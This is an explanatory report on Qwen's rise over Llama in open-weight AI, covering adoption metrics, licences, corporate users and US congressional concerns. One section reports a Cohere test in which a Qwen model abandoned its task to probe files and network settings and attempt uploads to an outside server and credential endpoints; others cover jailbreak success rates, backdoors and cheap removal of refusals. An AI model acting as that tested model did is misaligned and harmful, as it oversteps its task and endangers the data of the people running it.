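# How Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama in open-weight AI, and how Americans responded

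## What are Qwen and Llama, and why did developers move from one to the other?

Qwen and Llama are two families of large language models, AI systems that write text and computer code by predicting one fragment after another. The Chinese technology company Alibaba develops Qwen, and Meta, the American owner of Facebook and Instagram, developed Llama. Both companies let outsiders download their models and build on them. Llama was the usual choice for most of 2023 and 2024, but Qwen took its place during 2025, so a good deal of American research and some American products came to depend on a Chinese company's models.

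### Open weights, closed models and open source

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts to improve the model's predictions. A model's size is usually given as its number of parameters, in billions (B). A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it under the terms of a licence. A closed model stays on computers its developer controls, and customers use it through an API, which lets their software send requests and receive answers.

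Strictly speaking, an open-source model comes with its training data and training code as well as its weights, so that other people can study how the developer made it. Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*, the August 2025 essay in which the researcher Nathan Lambert launched a campaign for such models, uses the term only in this sense and calls these releases uncommon. Neither Qwen nor Llama meets this definition. Companies often write "open source" when they mean open weights, as Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, habitually does.

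Developers usually get open-weight models from Hugging Face, a US-based site that hosts the files. If they run the downloaded weights on their own machines (self-hosting), no data goes to the model's maker. Many developers also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of their own task, such as a company's past customer enquiries. If they upload the result and name the original as its base, Hugging Face lists it as a derivative.

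The hardware a developer needs to run a model depends on the model's size. At the common precision of 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes, so an 8B model needs about 16 gigabytes of memory for its weights alone, which fits on a single good graphics card. A 0.6B model needs just over one gigabyte, while a 400B model needs 800 gigabytes, which requires a server with many processors. Storing each parameter in fewer bits reduces the memory needed but sacrifices some quality.

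### Two families, 2023 to 2026

Meta launched Llama in February 2023 (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). The first models ranged from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, and researchers adopted them partly because those sizes fit on popular graphics processors. Alibaba released its first downloadable Qwen models that August, but they had a much smaller following.

Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and the more popular Llama 3.1 in July (Lambert and Brand, 2026). The largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters, and Zuckerberg presented it in *Open Source AI is the Path Forward* (2024) as the first open model at the level of the best closed ones. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, in seven sizes from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), the most detailed study of how people use open-weight models, treats that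 release as the turning point in Qwen's rise.

Around the start of 2025, DeepSeek, another Chinese company, released two very large models, V3 and R1, under permissive terms, and Meta was no longer alone at the top of the open-weight market. Meta responded with Llama 4 in April 2025, the same month Qwen3 came out. Qwen3 models ranged from 0.6B to 235B parameters, while Llama 4 came in two sizes, 109B and 400B. Meta also announced a still larger Llama 4 model, "Behemoth", but never released it, which Siegler, a technology writer, cites as a warning against talking about models before they are ready.

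After that month, Alibaba released improved versions of Qwen3 in the summer of 2025 and followed them with Qwen3.5 in February 2026, while Meta released no successor to Llama 4. At the start of 2026, Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* that Meta was neither updating nor supporting the Llama models, although they were still the most downloaded in the West.

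### Why developers moved

Most explanations of the move come from people who track adoption figures, especially Lambert, rather than from surveys of the developers who switched. The order of events can at least rule out some causes as the start of the shift. By Lambert and Brand's count, Llama's share of new derivatives peaked in August 2024. (Lambert's earlier essay puts the peak in the autumn.) Qwen's share began its lasting climb with Qwen2.5 in September, so whatever started the shift was in place by then.

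Lambert wrote in Interconnects that Chinese open-weight models led because they were the smartest available, and that licences, sizes and documentation were secondary. The measurements behind this are sound but limited. On Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, the best Chinese open-weight model passed the best American one in December 2024, and an index of standard benchmarks from the firm Artificial Analysis shows a similar pattern. But that Chinese model was DeepSeek V3, not a Qwen model, and it took the lead about three months after Qwen's climb began. Lambert and Brand's charts follow only the highest-scoring model from each region, so they don't show whether a developer choosing among 3B or 8B models in late 2024 would have found Qwen better than Llama. Lambert and Brand suggest that a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in adoption,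 since people choose the best model by default. That is plausible, but they infer it from two curves that moved together.

Qwen's small models are the better-documented explanation for the move. Models under 10B parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track, and the two attribute Qwen's lead over other developers to its small models. Among very large models, Lambert found that developers preferred DeepSeek's to Qwen's. This is what one would expect if people came to Qwen for models they could run and fine-tune cheaply. Llama 4 then offered them little alternative, since even its smaller version needs well over 200 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits. Two facts suggest that size is not the whole explanation. Meta also released 1B and 3B Llama models in September 2024, so Qwen was not alone in offering small models when its rise began. Automated software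 also downloads small models repeatedly, which inflates their download counts.

Researchers also favored Qwen because it suited their experiments. After DeepSeek's R1, much academic work turned to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model attempts a mathematics or programming problem, usually several times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The method can't improve a model that never succeeds. If a model solves a given problem one time in five, eight attempts will include at least one success with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. If it succeeds one time in a hundred, the probability falls to about 8%. A small model that is already good at mathematics is therefore much easier to experiment on than a weak one, and Interconnects reports that researchers did this work largely on Qwen because of its strength in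 mathematics, code and science. Lambert works in the field and is a credible source on its practices, but the essay gives no count of papers. This research strengthened Qwen's position after its climb had already started.

Licences are harder to judge, because the difference in terms is plain and its effect is not. Alibaba released the Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence. It allows anyone to use, change and sell the work at any scale, and it includes a grant of patent rights. People who pass the work on must keep the licence and notices with it and mark the files they have changed. Meta wrote its own contract. The Llama 3.1 Community License also permits free commercial use, with conditions:

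- A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse.
- Anyone who distributes a model built on Llama must display the words "Built with Llama" and begin the new model's name with "Llama".
- All users must keep to Meta's list of prohibited uses.

With Llama 4, Meta went further and withheld the licence from individuals and companies based in the European Union. In 2024, Alibaba released most sizes of Qwen2.5 under the Apache 2.0 licence, but it barred commercial use of the 3B model and required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to ask permission to use the 72B model.

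Hardly any developer comes near 700 million users, but the rest still have to read the contract and decide whether a planned use complies, a point that Interconnects makes against Llama. IntuitionLabs, in a survey of model licences, advises legal teams to check the terms of the exact model they plan to deploy, because terms change between releases. A familiar licence shortens that work. Some developers clearly disliked Llama's terms. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed a later Meta model under Apache 2.0 as a step up from "the janky Llama licenses of old". Yet Llama built its lead under those licences, and Lambert has described them inconsistently. In a 2025 essay he calls the Llama licence restrictive and says the models succeeded in spite of it, while Lambert and Brand credit the success of Llama 3 partly to a "permissive license". Simpler terms removed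 an obstacle for Qwen, but nobody has shown how many developers it had stopped.

Popular accounts of Llama's decline tend to feature the release of Llama 4, which was poorly received. In April 2025, critics alleged that Meta had manipulated test results. A Meta executive posted at the time that the claim that the company had trained on test sets was "simply not true" (Fortune, 2026). (Training on a test's questions inflates a model's score.) A year later, Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described a "middling reaction" to the Llama family among users and on independent rankings. Meta itself said in 2026 that its new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick, the 400B model, with less than a tenth of the computing power.

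Llama's share of new derivatives had already been falling for months when Llama 4 appeared, so Llama 4 cannot have started the shift, but it did end the prospect of a recovery. Developers who had waited for Meta's next generation got two models that were too large for most of them, then nothing else under the Llama name for the rest of the year, while Alibaba kept releasing models. The lack of new models probably hurt Llama more than the disputed test scores did, though this too is inferred from timing.

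### Meta's policy after Llama 4

In July 2024 Zuckerberg had given commercial and safety reasons for openness. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes him arguing that competition in AI was so close that giving away any one model would not surrender a large advantage. He also argued that wide access would let governments and large institutions use their greater computing power to keep bad actors in check. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Meta could afford the policy because, unlike its rivals, it did not rely on selling access to models.

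A year later, Zuckerberg qualified this in a letter of 30 July 2025 on "personal superintelligence". He wrote that the benefits should reach the world as broadly as possible, but that such systems would raise new safety concerns and Meta would have to be careful about what it opened. Bellan (2025), in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*, read this as a change of course. Meta disputed that reading, and a spokesperson told reporters that the company had never released everything it developed and expected to train "a mix of open and closed models going forward", according to Inside Telecom's *Meta’s AI Ambitions Collide the Open-Source Dream*.

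Meta's next model, Muse Spark, was closed. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), dated 8 April, announced that the model was available through Meta's website and app, with API access for a few selected users. Fortune (2026) observed that this made it even less accessible than competitors' paid models, which anyone could buy access to. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

Meta began releasing open-weight models again on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30B model made by distillation, which meant training it on the outputs of the larger Muse Spark. The model is small enough to run on a personal computer, and Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends it for private and low-cost local use. Meta released it under Apache 2.0, the same licence as Qwen3. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published the same day, Zuckerberg wrote that "we will resume releasing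 some open source models soon". He was acknowledging that Meta had stopped, and by saying "some" he promised less than Meta had delivered in the Llama years. He added that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for each release.

On 15 October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the larger release, an 816B model for programming and other long tasks. Running it on desktop computers takes two of Apple's most powerful Mac Studios, with a terabyte of memory between them. Meta had returned to open weights using Qwen's licence for its small model, but for this one it went back to a licence of its own, with "limited commercial terms" that Meta says let "many developers" use it free of charge. Siegler expects Meta to hold back the weights of "Watermelon", a stronger model it has only hinted at so far, and to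 release smaller models distilled from it.

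## When did Qwen pass Llama, and what do the counts show?

Qwen passed Llama as a base for new derivatives between late 2024 and May 2025, and in total downloads around the end of August 2025. Both dates come from *The ATOM Report* and depend on the counting method. Qwen is now well ahead of Llama in downloads, derivatives and research papers, but by very different margins. On OpenRouter, an online service that publishes how much text each model processes, DeepSeek and Xiaomi led at the start of 2026.

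### How the ATOM Report counts

Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. All of them produce text, and some also accept images. The list leaves out image generators and embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search. The figures grew out of Lambert's campaign for American open models, but he and Brand publish their list, so anyone can check which models they included.

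In their data, a download is any request to Hugging Face for a model's files, whether from a person or a program. Hugging Face gave them historical figures for six large developers, including Alibaba and Meta, from November 2023 to 10 July 2025. They cleaned these figures with an outlier test, which flags any day that falls outside the middle half of a model's daily figures by more than 2.5 times the width of that middle half. Since July 2025 they have used their own software to collect the public totals every day. From August onward they add each month's increase to the cleaned total without filtering it.

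They count a derivative if its named base model is on their list and it has more than five downloads. They exclude copies that only repackage a model for home computers, since these would inflate the counts for small, popular models.

### When Qwen moved ahead

Chinese models as a group passed American ones in cumulative downloads in late July 2025. Qwen alone had passed Llama in Lambert and Brand's September figures, which run to the end of August, by 325.4 million downloads to 323.7 million. The margin was about half of one percent, and Lambert and Brand had stopped filtering the data only weeks earlier, so a different filter could easily move the date.

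By March 2026, Qwen had 942.1 million downloads and Llama had 476.0 million. Qwen had gained about four times as many downloads as Llama over the previous six months. Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads in total, and American models had 723 million.

Cumulative totals are also slow to show a change. Llama had a head start, so Qwen must have been getting more new downloads than Llama for some time before its total caught up. Lambert and Brand's figures for derivatives show a change sooner because they give each family's share of the new derivatives each month.

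Qwen's lasting lead in new derivatives began between late 2024 and May 2025, months before its lead in downloads. The paper describes Llama as the leader in the second half of 2024. From May 2025 Qwen's share stayed at 40% or more, while Llama and Google's Gemma models held about 10% each. By February 2026 Qwen had 69% and Llama 11%. The paper also dates Qwen's lead to "as early as June 2024", but it attributes that month's spike mostly to spam that got past its five-download threshold, and Llama's share did not peak until August, at 44%.

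Making and uploading a derivative takes more effort than downloading a file, so the derivative shares are better evidence of what developers chose to work with. They still exclude fine-tuned models that companies keep private, and the spam of June 2024 shows that a few uploaders can distort a month's figures.

### Hugging Face's 2026 figures and Alibaba's claims

Hugging Face's *State of Open Models*, published on 14 August 2026, gives newer figures. It counts 2,045 million Qwen downloads since the start of the year, against 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. It also counts 151,448 Qwen derivatives. Hugging Face, as quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, says this is 4.7 times Llama's total, which implies about 32,000 Llama derivatives. Developers had been adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day.

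The next day, Alibaba announced larger numbers, with more than 3 billion downloads and more than 300,000 derivatives. Reports differ on what the 3 billion covers. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, wrote that Qwen had accumulated them in the past six months. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a China Daily article on the website of China's trade-promotion council, describes the figure as a cumulative total across all platforms, including ModelScope, Alibaba's site for distributing models. The second description is more plausible, because Rai's would require other platforms to have supplied nearly a billion downloads in half a year, on top of everything Hugging Face recorded since January.

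Alibaba's total is nearly 50% higher than the Hugging Face figure that news reports printed beside it. This gap affects how far ahead Qwen appears to be but, as TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* points out, not who is first.

The gap in derivatives probably comes from a looser definition. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. If the same ratio held in August, the looser count would have been about 270,000. Alibaba may have used the looser count and added models from ModelScope, but this is a guess based on the ratio.

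Hugging Face's total for 2026 can't be added to the ATOM Report's because the two overlap in time and differ in coverage. Lambert and Brand add up downloads of their chosen language models since November 2023, with a filter on the older data, while Hugging Face counts from January 2026 under its own rules. The monthly rates also differ: Lambert and Brand counted 153.6 million Qwen downloads in February 2026, while Hugging Face's total averages more than 270 million a month. Lambert and Brand warn that the release of Qwen3.5 may have made February unusually high. Growth during the spring and summer could explain some of the difference and coverage the rest, but the published totals don't show how much each contributed.

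### What download counts miss

The automatic requests that inflate the counts of small models come partly from software tests, which download a model whenever someone changes a program's code. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a program for running language models. Its tests download OPT-125M, an old model that very few people use.

Hugging Face's download totals may also badly understate commercial use. A company can download a model once, copy it to its own servers and use it to answer millions of customers. Cloud providers also keep copies for their clients, and Hugging Face doesn't count downloads from ModelScope.

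This matters for Qwen because so much of its lead comes from small models. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters had 32.9 million downloads. All the models that Lambert and Brand track from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI had 32.8 million combined. Several of these companies are known for very large models, which few people would load in an automatic test, so the comparison probably exaggerates Qwen's advantage over them.

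The comparison with Llama is fairer, because Meta's most popular models are small too. Llama's 8B model from July 2024 was still the most downloaded in its size class in May 2026, with 152.4 million downloads to 133.8 million for its closest Qwen rival. Older models have an advantage in these counts because they have had longer to collect downloads, and programmers have had more time to build them into their software.

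### Comparing models of the same size and age

Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) to allow for both size and age. They sort models into seven size classes and divide each model's downloads by the tenth-highest count in its class at the same number of days after release:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) ÷ C₁₀(b, t)

Here D is the number of downloads that model m has t days after its release, and C₁₀ is the tenth-highest number that models in size class b had reached at that age. A score above 1 means the model has more downloads than the tenth-place model had at the same age. The score uses tenth place instead of the average because one very popular model can pull the average of a class far above the typical model.

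Qwen3.5-4B, for example, had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days. The tenth-highest count at that age among models with 1B to 5B parameters was 500,000, so its score was 2.4 million ÷ 500,000 = 4.8. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had only slightly more downloads at the same age, 2.7 million, but it scored 13.1 because the tenth-highest count among models with 100B to 250B parameters was about 206,000.

| Model | Size class | 7 days | 14 days | 30 days | 60 days |
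|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1–5B | 7.0 | 8.9 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 100–250B | 7.4 | 4.9 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 100–250B | 19.2 | 10.2 | 13.1 | 13.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Super (Nvidia) | 100–250B | 17.0 | 19.4 | 14.9 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Over 250B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

By this measure, the two American models did better than the Qwen model closest to them in size. Lambert and Brand take the scores as a sign that American models stay popular long after release. There is good evidence of this for gpt-oss-120b, which still scored 20.3 after 180 days, but Nemotron 3 Super had only 60 days of data, and its score was falling.

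This size class also has few popular models. In May 2026 gpt-oss-120b had about six times as many downloads as the next model, so the tenth-placed model was a low standard of comparison. The scores suggest that developers who want a model of this size often pick an American one, but they don't measure how many developers want one.

RAM is calculated from download counts, so it also has their faults. DeepSeek V3.2 had 648,000 downloads after 90 days, well below the mark for its class, yet by 23 May 2026 it had 16 million and ranked fourth in that class. Users may have adopted it late, or automatic requests may have multiplied. Either way, its early scores did not predict the jump, which is a reason for caution about the scores in Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an online index that rates new models from their seventh day.

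### Text processed on OpenRouter

OpenRouter passes customers' requests to models that many companies run, and it records how many tokens, or fragments of text, each model processes. These counts measure use more closely than download counts do, and they produce a different ranking.

Lambert and Brand obtained OpenRouter's ten most used open-weight models for each month. Llama's share of those models' tokens fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, when no Llama model made the top ten, though some people may still have used one. DeepSeek gained most from this at first, with a peak of 75.6% in June 2025. In January 2026 it still led with 31.1%, and the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi had 27.2%, thanks to a model it had released the month before.

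Lambert and Brand write that all the usage data they have found correlates strongly with downloads. OpenRouter data fits this when models are grouped by country, with the Chinese share rising from 2.8% to 72.7% in 14 months, but not when they are grouped by company, because the company with the most downloads did not have the most tokens.

However, that is weak evidence against Qwen. A top-ten list favors a company with one very popular model over a company whose users are spread across dozens. People who run a small Qwen model on their own computer have no reason to send requests through OpenRouter. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter's data but decided not to rely on it, because the service has a narrow selection of models and a narrow user base, and its figures skew toward models that customers can't reach through an API elsewhere.

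Open Source For You's *Alibaba's Qwen Surpasses 3 Billion Downloads Globally* reports that Chinese models processed 34.25 trillion of OpenRouter's 69 trillion tokens, or about half, in the week of 3 to 9 August 2026. The total appears to include closed models, so this doesn't show a decline from the earlier 72.7%.

### Removing repeated downloads

Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, used its internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025, which let them count at most one download of a model per user per day. They covered 851,000 models of every kind, including image generators. To screen out old software that keeps fetching outdated models, they counted a download only if the model was less than a year old.

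In their results, Chinese developers were narrowly ahead of American ones, with 17.1% of downloads against 15.8% in the year to August 2025, counting only models that were new that year. Individuals and international online groups had most of the rest. DeepSeek's share was 9.6%, about twice Qwen's 4.6%, and Meta wasn't among the ten largest developers.

The counting rules lower Llama's share and probably Qwen's too. The one-year window excludes Llama 3.1, which came out in July 2024. The largest share of downloads, 16.4%, is credited to an account that repackages other developers' models, rather than to the developers who trained them.

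Different counting rules have produced two very different sets of figures from the same project. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* gives China 44.2% of downloads and the United States 27.9%. Its Chinese total of 2.7 billion downloads is larger than the 2.2 billion in Longpre and colleagues' entire study, so the two cannot come from the same count. The Decoder's figures probably come from the project's online dashboard, which uses public data and includes repeated downloads. China leads by about sixteen percentage points in The Decoder's figures and by about one point in the study.

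### What researchers use

Research papers offer a check that doesn't depend on Hugging Face. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched the text of 21 million scientific articles for the names of language models. Dunivin then used trained classifiers to filter out other meanings of those names, such as llama the animal, and to separate papers that used a model from those that only mentioned one. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

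Dunivin separates papers that use one family of models from papers that use several. Single-family papers are better evidence of what researchers choose, because papers that compare models tend to include all the well-known ones. In the first half of 2026, 7,097 single-family papers used an open-weight family, with Qwen used in 49.9% of them and Llama in about 19%. Among all single-family papers, OpenAI's GPT models, nearly all of them closed, were still twice as common as Qwen, at 44.2% to 22.0%.

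Much of Qwen's lead in research comes from researchers in China. Dunivin estimated the probability that a paper using a single model family would use a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, adjusting for the paper's field. It was 37.1% if the first or last author worked at a Chinese institution and 9.2% if neither had any visible link to China. Papers with no visible link were twice as likely, at 18.5%, to use an open-weight model from elsewhere. But Chinese models have spread beyond China, as these papers' probability of using one rose from 0.3% in 2023 to 9.2% in 2026.

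These estimates are less certain than the overall ranking because Dunivin could identify an author's country for only 39.5% of the 2026 single-family papers that used Qwen.

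## Which Western companies use Qwen, and what does depending on it risk?

Airbnb is the best-documented Western user of Qwen. It runs Qwen models for customer service on US-based servers, so Alibaba does not receive its customers' data. Local hosting protects less against the other risks, because a downloaded model keeps the political slant it learned in training and may have rare faults that ordinary tests miss. Two US House committees examined these risks between April and November 2026, though the safety tests they first cited against Airbnb's choice were run on DeepSeek's models.

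### What Airbnb's chief executive said

Airbnb's customer-service agent used 13 models from suppliers that included OpenAI, Alibaba and Google, its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in an October 2025 interview (Lung, 2025, *Chesky says OpenAI tools not ready for ChatGPT tie-up with Airbnb app*). "We're relying a lot on Alibaba's Qwen model," he said, calling it very good, fast and cheap. He said Airbnb also used OpenAI's latest models, but not much "in production", because others were faster and cheaper.

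In the same interview, Chesky said an OpenAI product was not "quite ready". He was talking about a new feature that lets people use other companies' apps inside ChatGPT, which Airbnb had decided not to join for the time being. Some later accounts, including ciw.news' *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains*, instead apply the remark to Airbnb's choice of customer-service model. Chesky's stated reasons for using Qwen were quality, speed and price.

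Airbnb later told House investigators that one customized Qwen model powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Another customized Qwen model summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb has also said that its agent reduced the number of users who needed a human representative by 15%. Because the agent uses 13 models, outsiders can't tell how much of that reduction is due to Qwen.

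### Other users, and the "80% of startups" figure

Thinking Machines Lab, an American startup led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, offers Qwen to its customers. Its fine-tuning service, Tinker, launched in October 2025 with eight Qwen models among its choices, The Wire China reported. Distributing Qwen is different from relying on it as Airbnb does. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* names Uber as another user. Lambert told The Wire China that he knew of highly valued American startups training on Qwen or other Chinese models, but did not name them.

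Several well-known examples of American companies using Chinese AI involve Kimi, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, rather than Qwen. Jones (2026) reported in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* that Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi and disclosed this only after the release. The investment firm Social Capital also moved work to Kimi, and the delivery company DoorDash uses it to review simpler code. Alibaba is an investor in Moonshot, but Kimi and Qwen are separate families of models.

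The claim that 80% of American AI startups use Chinese models comes from a figure that Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave in The Economist. He meant 80% of the startups that pitched to his firm and used open-source models, a group he later put at 20% to 30% of applicants, according to ciw.news. Together, these figures imply that 16% to 24% of the firm's applicants used Chinese models of any kind, not only Qwen. The ciw.news article explains the correction, but the summary at the top still gives 80% of American AI startups.

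### The House letter and Airbnb's reply

On 29 April 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Chesky about three risks of using Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They said the models censor and distort information as Chinese law requires. They also said the models have weak safeguards, complying too readily with malicious requests and sometimes writing insecure code. Finally, they warned that a company that reaches a model through an API may expose its data to firms under Chinese jurisdiction.

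The chairmen tied the third risk to API access, as opposed to a company running a model on "infrastructure it controls". They asked Airbnb which it did, so they apparently did not yet know whether the risk applied. They also wrote that Airbnb relied on Qwen "over American alternatives", omitting the OpenAI and Google models that Chesky mentioned in the interview they cited.

Chesky told the press in May that Airbnb was not a customer of Alibaba and said, "We are not providing data to any Chinese companies" (quoted by Lung in *Airbnb's Chesky says US 'misunderstanding' use of Chinese open-source AI models*). The committees later reported that Airbnb runs its Qwen models on US-based servers and has paid nothing to a Chinese developer, which supports him. But he went too far in saying that an open-source model "does not have access to data", because an assistant has to read a customer's message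 to answer it. The risk depends on whether the data can then leave the machine.

### Data exposure

Customers who use Qwen through Alibaba's API send their requests to computers run by a company that must obey Chinese law, including a 2017 law that requires companies to assist state intelligence work. The chairmen argued that even small fragments, such as single prompts, could add up to a detailed picture of a business. Alibaba normally receives no data when customers host the model themselves. The committees accepted that hosting the models on American servers makes it much less likely that user data will go straight to China, IANS reported.

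Self-hosting does not remove the risk entirely. A language model only produces text, but many companies connect models to software that runs the commands in that text. A self-hosted model connected to such software, with unrestricted internet access, could in principle send files anywhere.

In October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere published *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, which describes a test of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model Alibaba had released in August. The task, from a Microsoft benchmark, was to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. In one run, the model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools. It then issued commands instead of doing the task. They listed the files in a temporary folder, looked for file-transfer tools, read the machine's network settings and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba storage location in Beijing.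 The upload failed because the test machine had no outside connection.

This happened in fewer than one call in 100,000, and a fresh run of the same prompt produced a correct rule. Cohere then gave the model the opening of its own command and sampled hundreds of continuations. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in 23% to 36% of them, the model tried to reach an address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Those percentages apply only once the model has started such a command, so they don't measure how often it would start one in ordinary use.

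Cohere could not tell whether Alibaba had intended the behavior. Researchers who spoke to TechCrunch thought it was more likely a leftover from training than espionage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026). The upload contained a placeholder rather than user data, which fits their view. Cornelißen (2026) wrote in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* that Alibaba had not commented by the following day. Cohere sells competing models for companies to run privately, so it gains if customers distrust Qwen. Whatever the cause, a company that lets a model run commands should block the outside connections it doesn't need.

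### Censorship

In October 2026, CBS News reported on research that found China-friendly narratives and censorship in Qwen. The model's output did not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. The press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) tested Qwen and two other Chinese systems. The head of RSF's investigation desk called such models "a state‑of‑the‑art instrument for tight control over information" in the group's *Controlling information in the age of AI*.

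Self-hosting does not solve this problem, because the slant is in the weights. Fine-tuning may not remove it either. The Jamestown Foundation reports that the China Media Project studied a Ugandan chatbot fine-tuned from Qwen3 and found that it repeated Beijing's preferred narratives about China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government. One chatbot does not show that fine-tuning always fails, but the slant remained after its makers had adapted the model to another country and language. API access may be worse, since a provider can also filter answers.

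American models also pick up some of the same slant. Fortune (2026) reported on a study that compared models' answers in different languages. Anthropic's models were more favorable to China's leaders and institutions when answering in Chinese, in 68.8% of cases for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The study suggests that state propaganda can enter a model through ordinary training text without anyone intending it. Because the study compared each model with itself, it does not show that Claude is as restricted as Qwen.

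How much this matters depends on the product. An assistant that changes bookings will rarely need to discuss Hong Kong, but a tutor or a news summarizer might do so every day.

### Weak safeguards and insecure code

The April letter cited test results on this risk. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, had found that a model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common tricks to get around its safeguards, versus 8% for comparable American models. The network company Cisco reported that all of its attacks succeeded, and the security firm CrowdStrike found that politically sensitive terms in a prompt made insecure code more likely.

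All three results concern DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes the work behind the CAISI figures, and Cisco tested the same DeepSeek model, R1. The chairmen extended the results to Qwen by arguing that Alibaba is under the same "ideological conditioning mandates" and that Qwen therefore has identical weaknesses. This argument is weak for the first two results because rules about political content don't determine how readily a model will help someone write malware. That depends largely on how much safety training its developer gives it. The argument is stronger for CrowdStrike's result, which political terms seem to have triggered, but someone would still have to test Qwen for the same effect.

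CAISI does not appear to have published an evaluation of Qwen, even though Qwen is the most downloaded model family. Its published work on Chinese models covers DeepSeek, Kimi K2 Thinking and, more recently, Zhipu's GLM models. The letter's evidence doesn't show whether Qwen's safeguards are as weak as R1's or much stronger.

A company that self-hosts a model must supply its own filters against misuse by customers, while an API provider may supply some. Anyone who self-hosts a model can also remove its safeguards. The committees later cited a test in which spending an estimated $4,400 cut a Zhipu model's refusals from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). But American open models are just as open to retraining, and criminals can download Qwen whether or not Airbnb uses it. This is more a reason to worry about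 the release of powerful weights than about a particular company's dependence on them.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is behavior that a developer, or someone who tampers with the model, trains into it to appear only after a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The chairmen asked Airbnb whether anyone had independently checked its Qwen weights for backdoors. They did not claim to know of one, and Cohere's finding does not show that one exists. Self-hosting does not stop a backdoor from producing bad code or bad advice, but it lets the user block connections and keep a fixed copy of the weights to examine.

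Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, said in May that the origin of an open-source model should matter less, because a community watches over it and would notice if something went wrong. Such oversight works better for ordinary software, where programmers can read the code line by line. Nobody can read a model's billions of parameters that way, and Alibaba does not publish Qwen's training data, so outsiders mostly have to test what the model does.

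Cohere's figures show how easily tests can miss a rare fault. If a fault appears once in 100,000 calls, the chance of seeing it in 10,000 calls is 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%. A tester would need about 300,000 calls for a 95% chance. A deliberate backdoor could be even harder to find, because the tester might never use the trigger. A clean test is therefore weak evidence that a model, from any country, has no backdoor.

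### Distillation

American officials also accuse Alibaba of building Qwen partly by distilling American models. In a memorandum of 23 April 2026 (NSTM-4), the White House accused Chinese developers in general of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI said in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that Alibaba had used distillation to improve Qwen. They also said that six Chinese developers, including Alibaba, had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and described how such developers hide behind networks of proxies. Caixin Global (2026) lists Claude models and GPT-5 among those that Alibaba allegedly distilled in late 2025.

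The agencies say this violates American companies' terms of use. It is less clear whether this breaks a law. Caixin Global reports that neither American nor Chinese law has a usable definition of distillation, and that American companies have therefore lobbied their government instead of suing.

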